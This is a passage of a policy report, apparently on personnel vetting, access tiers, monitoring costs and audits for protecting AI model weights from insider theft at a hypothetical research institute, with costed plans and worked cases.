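### The SL5 Standard's five sensitivity levels

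*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company would need to resist the most capable states. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard gives every job a sensitivity level from 1 (ordinary access to company systems) to 5 (custody of the model weights). RAND's levels instead rank the protection of a whole system.

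| Sensitivity level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 2 | Same form, deeper checks | As level 1 | As level 1 |
| 3 | Same form, deeper checks again | More intensive | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
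| 4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and referees | More intensive again | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| 5 | As level 4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of all work in restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

A separate framework document specifies the exact checks and the events that trigger an alert. Moving to a more sensitive job also triggers new screening. This covers people who gain access later, whom Britain's certificate scheme misses. Only level 5 staff may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be there at all times.

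Thiergart and colleagues call these levels the closest that private vetting can feasibly get to a government clearance, but they leave open whether it can ever be enough against a top state operation. The alternative is government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Under a later version of the screening rules, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, companies could use the five levels on their own or form a partnership with the government. The task force says a partnership would give the strongest assurance.

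Checking government records would still do little to identify someone with a clean past, such as Ana Montes. The draft standard also relies on two-person approval to make up for the limits of private vetting. A public institute that chooses not to hold such valuable targets doesn't have to settle the question.

In their Just Security article on foreign AI staff, Khawam and Schnabel propose lighter vetting that increases with an employee's access. Most employees would get only a check of their immigration status and a search of restricted lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons or hacking would also answer questions about their contacts with certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and an assessment based on the government's clearance guidelines, which cover foreign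 influence and financial vulnerability.

The two schemes differ greatly in workload. If the hypothetical institute put the 12 people who handle model weights at sensitivity level 5 and the other 388 at level 1, it would process about 270 long disclosure forms a year. Under Khawam and Schnabel's scheme, it would need the detailed questionnaire for only 12 people. Their scheme suits an institute better, with two changes. First, they wrote it for foreign employees, but an institute should apply the same tiers to citizens. Second, their screening questions come from export rules that count continuing contact with a country's "nationals", which would include a researcher's regular calls to a parent who is a citizen of that country. The institute should ask instead about official, employment and financial ties to the country.

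### What continuous vetting finds

*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board's blog, reports that the automated record searches in the American continuous vetting system produce about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per hundred people each quarter. At that rate, the invented institute would get about 18 alerts a year if it enrolled everyone, and about one every two years if it enrolled only the 12. The institute's actual rate could differ, since doctoral students don't resemble the cleared workforce.

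The number of open US investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter, which *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* attributes to an influx of alerts. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review each one. These figures measure workload and do not show how many thefts monitoring prevented.

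More frequent record checks catch changes that a five-yearly review would miss for years. But nothing in Ding's case would obviously have appeared in a police or credit file while he was uploading Google's documents. An institute outside the clearance system can't join the government's record-checking service. Its own version would be a yearly disclosure form for people with sensitive access, a new search of restricted lists, and a requirement to report new outside posts within a few weeks.

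### Software that looks for suspicious behaviour

Software that monitors behaviour on a network could detect what records miss, but the evidence for it comes largely from synthetic data. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested detectors on 76,622 daily records of users' activity, of which 1.26% were malicious. The paper describes the data as real, but they are synthetic. Its improved method cut false alarms from about 80 a day to six, which would still mean more than 2,000 a year. Another method produced only one false alarm every two or three days, but it caught almost no malicious users.

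Vendors' accuracy scores can hide this problem. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), another synthetic test, two AI models got the same score for their verdicts, but one had a false-alarm rate of 2.1% and referred three people for investigation, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and referred 41. Newer models may well do better than either, but a buyer should still ask how many innocent people the product would flag in a month.

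Automatically counting colleagues' suspicions is riskier still. The simulation in *HBEE* (2026) suggests that a system that flags the most suspected person may disproportionately flag innocent people if the real offender adapts. The paper also warns that illness, family trouble, a new role or neurodivergence can look like a threat. A postdoc who starts logging in at 3 a.m., for instance, is much more likely to be caring for a baby than stealing a model.

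### Support, reporting and fair inquiry

A colleague's report did more to expose Ana Montes than her polygraph did. According to the FBI's account, a co-worker at the Defense Intelligence Agency told a security official in 1996 that Montes might be under Cuban influence. Montes admitted nothing when the official interviewed her, and he filed the report. Four years later, he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and remembered it. The report hadn't stopped her, but keeping a written record of it helped identify her.

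One case can't show how often reports work. *Our Approach*, by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, argues that studying "the last bad guy" is a poor way to find the next one, and that useful warning signs come from dozens or hundreds of cases. Official guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues cites compelling evidence that disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. That is a reason to act on conflicts early, but not to treat everyone who quarrels with a supervisor as a suspect, since such quarrels are common in universities.

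Evidence that staff support prevents theft is thin. *Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance* (2021), from the British government's Industry Security Assurance Centre, expects employers of cleared staff to provide "aftercare", which includes welfare as well as monitoring and discipline, but gives no figures on results. The main argument for support is that someone with a debt, an expiring visa or a threatened relative is easier to recruit if the recruiter is the only one offering help. An institute can offer a hardship loan, an immigration lawyer and a confidential contact outside the person's department. This support does some good even if none of the recipients would have stolen anything.

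People will report worries only if they trust what happens next. The institute can handle other worries with the same steps it uses for an undisclosed tie, starting with documents and a reversible cut in access. It should tell the person what the concern is unless that would destroy evidence, and restore their access promptly if the concern proves unfounded. It should also record baseless reports, because a cluster of them about researchers from one country would be a warning sign of bias among the people reporting. The evidence on the effects of fair inquiries is indirect, but an unfair inquiry plainly discourages the next person from coming forward.

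### What monitoring costs a research group

Monitoring reduces many people's privacy to catch very few offenders. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open problem whether companies in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, can do the monitoring they propose. European institutes face similar limits. An institute can more easily defend logging who opened the model weights, which addresses a specific danger, than logging everything a researcher types, which will include medical appointments and complaints about the director. Staff who think the institute reads their messages may also stop using them to report problems.

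Controls also slow research. The draft standard bans interactive coding wherever the weights are and requires all code to be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. Researchers often work by repeated trial and error, so these rules could delay each small idea by hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who stressed either the need for strong security or its expense mostly accepted the other point. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

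The most dangerous side effect of access controls is that researchers evade them. RAND notes that researchers may copy weights to a separate server just to use them, which creates untracked copies with weaker protection. A student who waits two days for permission to run a ten-minute experiment has a strong incentive to keep a private copy next time. The institute would then have logs for the official copy but not for the private one, which is the most likely to leak. It should measure how long people wait for approval and treat long waits as a security fault.

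### How each control fails

| Control | How it fails | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Named access list | The system grants access to people who aren't on the list | A monthly comparison of the list with the actual permissions |
| Use without copying | A debugging tool or forgotten backup exposes the file | A search of all storage for files of the right size, and a hired tester who tries to extract the weights |
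| Output limit | Several accounts pool their allowances, or one route has no limit | Total outgoing data by project, and a test transfer of a harmless large file |
| Two-person approval | The approver never looks, or one person controls both accounts | Planted requests with no good reason, and the share of requests refused |
| Logs | Nobody reads them, or exceptions hide real theft | A staged theft, timed until someone asks about it |
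| Removal of access | The personnel office doesn't tell the administrator | Accounts still open a day after a departure or change of role |
| Continuous vetting | Alerts pile up, or the harm leaves no public record | The age of the oldest unresolved alert |
| Support and reporting | People fear the consequences and stay silent | An anonymous survey asking whether staff would report a worry, and to whom |

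A year without reported incidents may only mean that nobody noticed any, so the institute should run tests. A staff member with the director's written permission could try to send a 140-gigabyte dummy file to an outside address on a Friday evening. If nobody has asked about the transfer by Monday, the institute's logs don't yet protect against this kind of theft.

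## What one institute could realistically impose: a costed plan

The hypothetical 400-person institute could run a vetting plan for $104,000 to $557,000 in its first year. Most of the money would pay for staff, because background checks are cheap but following them up takes time. Only 12 people would go through full vetting.

### Three access tiers

A person's access tier depends on what their account lets them do. The 288 people in the open tier work with published models. The 100 people in the query tier, including most of the institute's 60 visitors, can send inputs to unreleased models and read the answers. The 12 people in the copy tier can copy the weights or change access rights. An administrator who can't read the weights still belongs in the copy tier if she could give herself permission to read them.

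| | Open tier | Query tier | Copy tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 288 | 100 | 12 |
| Checks | Identity in person, right to work, highest degree | Open-tier checks, plus posts, funding and contracts from the past five years and a search of restricted entity lists | Query-tier checks, plus past employers, publications, full contracts, company directorships, an interview and, where the law allows, a criminal record check |
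| Renewal | When the role changes | Every two years; new outside posts reported within 30 days | Disclosure form every year, full checks every three; new posts and serious money trouble reported within 30 days |
| Monitoring | Ordinary network logs | Usage caps and an alert for bulk queries | Log of every access, output limit, second approver for copies, two weeks' compulsory leave a year |
| Who decides | Personnel office | Project leader and research security officer | Deputy director, research security officer and a researcher from another group |
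| Appeal | Head of personnel | Deputy director | Member of the governing board, advised by an outside reviewer |

The project leader has no vote on the copy tier because she usually wants the new person to start quickly. Any administrator on duty may suspend an account in an emergency, but only the panel may grant copy access.

Staff who move up from the query tier need only the checks they haven't had yet. The US government does something similar for people it has already vetted, and the Performance Accountability Council reports that the Pentagon takes about two days to accept them into a new post.

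The plan leaves out routine credit reports, which cost very little but would flag too many doctoral students.

### What the plan would cost

The largest cost is a research security officer, who runs the checks and follows up on the results. These estimates of the officer's hours are assumptions, which an institute should replace with its own figures after a few months.

| Task in the first year | Sum | Hours |
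|---|---|---|
| Vetting the copy tier | 12 people × 16 hours | 192 |
| Checking the query tier | 100 × 2 hours | 200 |
| Checking records for the open tier | 288 × 20 minutes | 96 |
| Following up flags | 6 × 10 hours | 60 |
| Comparing the access list with the system | 12 months × 4 hours | 48 |
| Training, tests and reports | | 200 |
| Total | | 796 |

A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, so this is roughly half a post. By comparison, the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) records that Northeastern University, a far larger institution, had one and a half full-time staff working on research security compliance.

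Pay for this work varies a lot. The Research Foundation for SUNY's job advert *Research Security Administrator* offers $65,000 to $80,000 for a post in Albany, New York, while the University of Southern California's *Research Security Analyst* offers $128,737 to $143,272. Employers also pay for benefits such as pensions and health insurance. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), wages make up 61.2% of what American state and local governments spend on an employee, so dividing a salary by 0.612 gives a rough full cost.

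The institute also needs someone to read the access logs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay for information security analysts at $129,180. The low case pays for half a day of an analyst's time each week, and the high case two days.

The plan estimates the cost of outside checks from the price list of DCSA (2025), the American clearance agency. An institute generally can't buy from DCSA, but the prices are a fair guide to what the work costs. The low case uses the agency's cheapest investigation, at $197. The high case costs $2,864 a person, made up of a $455 investigation, a $280 search of public online information, a $1,139 interview and $990 for inquiries abroad. It also adds a $74 review of foreign ties for each member of the query tier.

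| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Research security officer | 0.5 × $65,000 ÷ 0.612 = $53,105 | 1 × $143,272 ÷ 0.612 = $234,105 |
| Log reader | 0.1 × $129,180 ÷ 0.612 = $21,108 | 0.4 × $129,180 ÷ 0.612 = $84,431 |
| Outside checks, copy tier | 12 × $197 = $2,364 | 12 × $2,864 = $34,368 |
| Outside checks, query tier | None | 100 × $74 = $7,400 |
| Computer systems | $12,500 | $147,050 |
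| Lawyer, outside reviewers, hardship loans | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $104,077 | $557,354 |

Outside checks make up only 2% of the cost in the low case and 7% in the high case. An institute that spends its whole budget on a screening firm will have no staff to read the firm's reports.

The computing estimate is the least reliable in the budget. Its figures come from *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022), a survey by COGR, an association of American research universities, and are for disclosure systems rather than a secure server for model weights. The estimate for the lawyer is a guess.

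COGR's survey also provides a rough check on the total. Four smaller institutions expected to spend an average of $100,202 in the first year of new federal disclosure rules, and 22 larger ones expected to spend an average of $444,008. Excluding computer costs, the averages are about $88,000 and $297,000, compared with $92,000 and $410,000 for the plan. The match is partly luck, since COGR was estimating the cost of disclosure for whole universities. COGR also wants the government to pay more of these costs, which gives it a reason to estimate high.

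A small institute might prefer one person for both jobs, although nobody else would then notice if that person stopped reading the logs. CareerBuilder's *Research Information Security & Compliance Manager* advertises a combined post in Charlotte, North Carolina, at $93,242 to $124,750, or about $152,000 to $204,000 with benefits.

British checks are cheap too. A standard package covering identity, right to work, job history and criminal record costs £71 to £103 before tax on a price list from the government's Digital Marketplace (2025). Another Digital Marketplace list (2026) prices a five-year job history at up to £38 and an education reference at up to £12. With both extras and a £12 global media search, vetting the 12 would cost just under £2,000. Basic criminal record checks took an average of 0.7 days in July, according to DBS's *Police Performance Information* (2026), so slow referees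 are a more likely cause of delay.

American grants will not cover much of the bill. Federal rules cap what universities can recover for administration at 26%, which COGR says prevents any meaningful reimbursement of new compliance costs. If a company wants the institute to guard a borrowed model, the institute should ask the company to pay for it.

### The first year, in order

The institute would first cut the 45 accounts to 12, because this needs no new staff and removes the most risk. Suppose 20 of the 33 surplus accounts belong to people who have left or finished their projects. An administrator can close those on the first day. The other 13 people still use the model, so they keep their access until the query server works, for six weeks at most. The administrator also has to look for copies that people made earlier, since closing an account doesn't delete them.

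In the second month, the deputy director writes a one-page description of each copy-tier role, covering what the holder can access, the worst they could do with that access, the checks the role therefore requires and who covers during their leave. If nobody can explain why a role needs to copy the weights, it loses copy access, and the number in the tier falls from 12 to 11. A lawyer reads the descriptions and the disclosure form before anyone else sees them.

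The institute announces the rules in the third month, before it vets anybody. Staff get two weeks to comment on a draft. They then have 60 days to correct old disclosures without punishment from the institute, although it can't promise that a funder will be as lenient. The administrator also runs the transfer test with a dummy file that month to get a baseline for later comparison.

A half-time officer vets the copy tier in months four to six. The work takes 192 hours, or roughly ten weeks at about 18 hours a week. Systems administrators go first because they can change everyone else's access. The officer vets four people at a time, and they keep their access during vetting unless something serious turns up. Someone from a partner institute should vet the officer.

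The query tier follows in months seven to nine, starting with people who test models for dangerous abilities. In the open tier, the officer only fills gaps in the records of people already there, and new arrivals get the checks as they join. The last three months are for a second transfer test, the outside review and a decision on the next year's budget. If the money runs out after month six, the institute will still have closed the surplus accounts and vetted the 12.

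From then on, a copy-tier recruit should expect to wait about three weeks, but can start work in the query tier once the shorter checks are done.

### A visiting student with a past post at a restricted entity

A doctoral student from a German university applies for a six-month visit to study how an unreleased model handles long documents. She needs only the model's answers, so she belongs in the query tier. She states on the form that she worked as a research assistant at a Chinese university for a year, ending in August 2024.

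The officer finds the university on a restricted list and compares its Chinese name with the one on the student's contract, to rule out a different university with a similar name. He then asks her whether the university still pays her, whether she has promised to return or share results, and whether she still has an account there. She replies that she has no remaining ties except one unfinished paper, and sends the contract.

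The project leader and the officer approve her within a week. She gets an account that has a usage cap and expires on the last day of her visit. They ask her to keep the unreleased model out of the unfinished paper, and the officer checks that no grant condition or export rule applies. They consider her nationality only where the law requires it. The work takes about three hours in total.

If she still held the post and would not give it up, the institute would offer her a project on published models. If her research changed and she needed to copy the weights, she would have to pass the copy-tier checks, which would take three weeks of her 26-week visit. She might do better to work in the isolated room with a member of the copy tier.

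If she had left the post off the form and the officer had found it in an old paper, he would ask her about it in writing before deciding anything, because students do forget short jobs. If she denied holding the post and her own contract showed that she had, he would have a good reason to refuse the visit.

### A long-serving engineer with debts and a hidden consultancy

An engineer has run the storage cluster for 14 years and belongs to the copy tier. In March, the payroll office receives a court order to deduct a debt from his wages. In April, the yearly search of business registers shows that a small software company lists him as a paid adviser. He had already been advising the company for two months when he signed the disclosure form in January, but he left the role off the form.

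The engineer's debt alone wouldn't change his access. UKSV's *Change of Personal Circumstances* (2026), guidance from Britain's vetting agency, tells clearance holders to report bankruptcy, a costly divorce or a large inheritance. The inheritance is included because any sudden change in someone's finances may need explaining. A welfare contact would offer the engineer a confidential talk and a hardship loan. The payroll office may tell the officer about the court order only if privacy law permits it and the copy-tier rules already provided for it.

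The consultancy matters more because the form had a clear question about it. An undisclosed employer and an urgent need for money are also more worrying together. The officer saves the logs, and the deputy director moves the engineer to query access on full pay while a colleague runs the cluster. They ask him for the contract and his invoices, find out who owns the company, and check every transfer he has made since November. This might take 20 hours over two weeks.

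Suppose the company makes booking software for dentists, he fixes its database at weekends, and the logs show nothing unusual. He says he hid the work because he was ashamed of the debt. The institute corrects the record, gives him a written warning and restores his copy access after three months. If it dismissed him, it would lose the person who knows the cluster best, and the rest of the staff would learn to hide their debts.

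If the company's owner has instead been asking how the institute stores its models, or the engineer can't say who pays him, the panel would permanently withdraw his copy access and begin disciplinary action. The institute would call the police if it found signs of theft or threats, as it would with any other undisclosed tie.

### Four alternatives

Some directors will want a tougher plan than this one, and others a cheaper one. The comparison of alternatives below assumes that 200 of the 400 people are foreign nationals, 120 of them from countries a ban would cover. The fourth alternative, getting rid of the target, has two versions.

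| Option | Recruits lost | Money | Delay | Attackers it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Perhaps 1 to 3 a year | $104,000 to $557,000 in the first year | 3 weeks for the copy tier, a few days for the query tier | Most careless insiders and lone thieves, some criminal groups |
| Nationality ban | 120 at once, then most applicants from those countries | Little for checks, a lot for lawyers and replacements | Months to refill 120 posts | Agents who hold the banned passports |
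| Clearance for everyone | About 200 | $91,000 to $1.2 million for investigations | 197 to 243 days | People with something in government files, including some agents |
| No added vetting | None | None | None | Nobody whom references and ordinary logs wouldn't stop |
| Weights moved to a secure site | Perhaps 5 of the 12 | At least $196,000 a year for two security staff, plus the building | 197 to 243 days if staff need clearances | Most criminal groups, many state operations |
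| Weights published | None | Almost none | None | Nobody, but there is nothing left to steal |

The figures for lost recruits are rough. Universities told the National Academies that research security was having a chilling effect on recruitment and retention, but they gave no counts.

A nationality ban is the worst value for money of the four options. The institute would lose nearly a third of its people, the ban would probably be unlawful without a statute authorising it, and it would not exclude the engineer with the hidden consultancy if he were a citizen.

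Clearance for everyone is mostly hypothetical, since governments clear people for classified work. If the American government agreed, investigating the 200 citizens would cost $91,000 at the $455 rate for Secret or $1,178,000 at the $5,890 rate for Top Secret. Staff could also face delays after being cleared. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have no reliable timeline for resolving alerts from continuous vetting, and that an open alert can hold up a move to another programme.

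Other countries are faster at the lower levels. AGSVA (2026), the Australian government's vetting agency, reports a median of 70 working days for the clearance that covers secret material and 184 for its highest level. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Scheme of Charges* (2026) lists a routine Security Check for aviation staff at £150, and Security Cleared Jobs' *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* gives a typical wait of six weeks. At that price, 400 checks would cost only £60,000, but eligibility and residence are obstacles.

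The institute could reasonably close its surplus accounts and do nothing more, which would leave a yearly chance of misuse of about 1.2%. Suppose the rest of the plan halves that chance to 0.6%. In the low case, the institute would then spend $104,000 to reduce the chance of theft by 0.6 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a theft would do more than about $17 million of damage. In the high case, the threshold is about $93 million.

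These thresholds depend on the invented rate of one misuse per thousand accounts a year, and nobody has good data for a better estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so it evidently doesn't count the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models by people who had been given access. If the true rate were ten times higher, the low threshold would fall below $2 million.

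Many academic models wouldn't reach $17 million, and an institute that holds only those could close the accounts, check the 12 briefly and stop there. A leading company's model could easily exceed that figure, since the *International AI Safety Report* puts the development cost of closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. An institute that has to pay a compliance officer anyway for federal disclosures can justify the plan at a lower threshold.

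A secure site makes sense for a few dangerous models. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has a facility for classified research with its own security office. Its advert for an *Assistant Facility Security Officer*, the deputy to the person in charge, offers $60,000 to $70,000 and requires someone who can get a Top Secret clearance. Two people at the bottom of that range would cost $196,000 a year with benefits, and the senior one would surely want a higher salary. Borrowing space at an existing site is cheaper. If the model belongs to a company, leaving the weights on the company's own servers is cheaper still.

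Publishing suits a model that is harmless and nearly finished. It costs nothing and the institute loses no staff over it, but it can't be undone, and it gives the model to every attacker in the table.

### Attackers the plan would not stop

The plan would not stop a determined state. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* includes experts' estimates of how often an operation by each class of attacker would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security.

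| Method | Criminal groups | States, standard operation | Most capable states, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an insider | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a candidate | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Success here means getting closer to the weights, which may fall short of a full copy. The experts also disagreed widely about human spying. The plan should do better than basic security because one bribed engineer can't approve his own copy, but nobody has measured how much better. Two colluding members of the copy tier would defeat that control.

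A trained agent with genuine documents and a real degree would probably pass every check in the copy tier. Gekker and colleagues think the commercial background checks most technology companies use are insufficient against state-backed recruits. Spending more would not easily fix this. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service.

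The plan would also miss a frightened employee who tells nobody about a threat and a tester who memorises a dangerous result. Protecting the storage system from outside hackers who exploit a software flaw is a job for the computing staff.

### When to decline the weights

An institute should refuse to hold weights that a state would plausibly spend $10 million to steal. A leading company's unreleased model probably qualifies, and a model that the institute has retrained to help with weapons might too. Researchers can often do the same work without the weights, through query access.

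Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise anyone who expects to need level 4 or 5 to plan buildings and vetting programmes years ahead. A university offered a model in September for a project starting in January has only a few months to prepare.

Regardless of which states are involved, the institute should refuse a loan if only one person can run the storage, because there would be no second approver and nobody to cover that person's leave. It should also refuse if the lender insists on citizenship conditions that the law forbids, if the security officer's salary ends before the loan does, or if the dummy file in its last test got out unnoticed. If it fails that test, it can ask for the loan again after passing.

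### What a funder could audit

A funder with read access to the system, the case files and the staff list can check most of the plan in two days. The thresholds below are suggestions, to be agreed before the first year begins so that nobody adjusts them afterwards.

| What the auditor checks | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who could copy the weights on a date the auditor picks | 12 people or fewer, each with a dated approval | More people than approvals, or a shared account |
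| Wait for copy access | Median of 15 working days or less | Over 30 days, or applicants withdrawing while they wait |
| Disclosures in the first year | Several people correct old omissions themselves | No corrections at all, or colleagues report most omissions |
| Open flags | Decided within 30 days, with written reasons | A backlog, or refusals that cite only a country |
| Flags among people with similar outside ties | Similar rates across ethnic groups | A gap that the outside reviewers can't explain |
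| Dummy-file transfer | Blocked, or questioned within an hour | Nobody asks, or the second result is no better than the first |
| Departures | Copy and query tiers lose people no faster than the open tier | Several people leave and mention the checks |
| The officer's post | Filled for at least ten months of the year | Vacant, or the officer also has copy access |

Auditors should count people as well as accounts, because an institute could reach 12 accounts by letting four students share one. They should also interview a few people from the query tier without a manager present and ask how they get hold of a model when the query server is down. If they use a copy on somebody's workstation, the access list is wrong.
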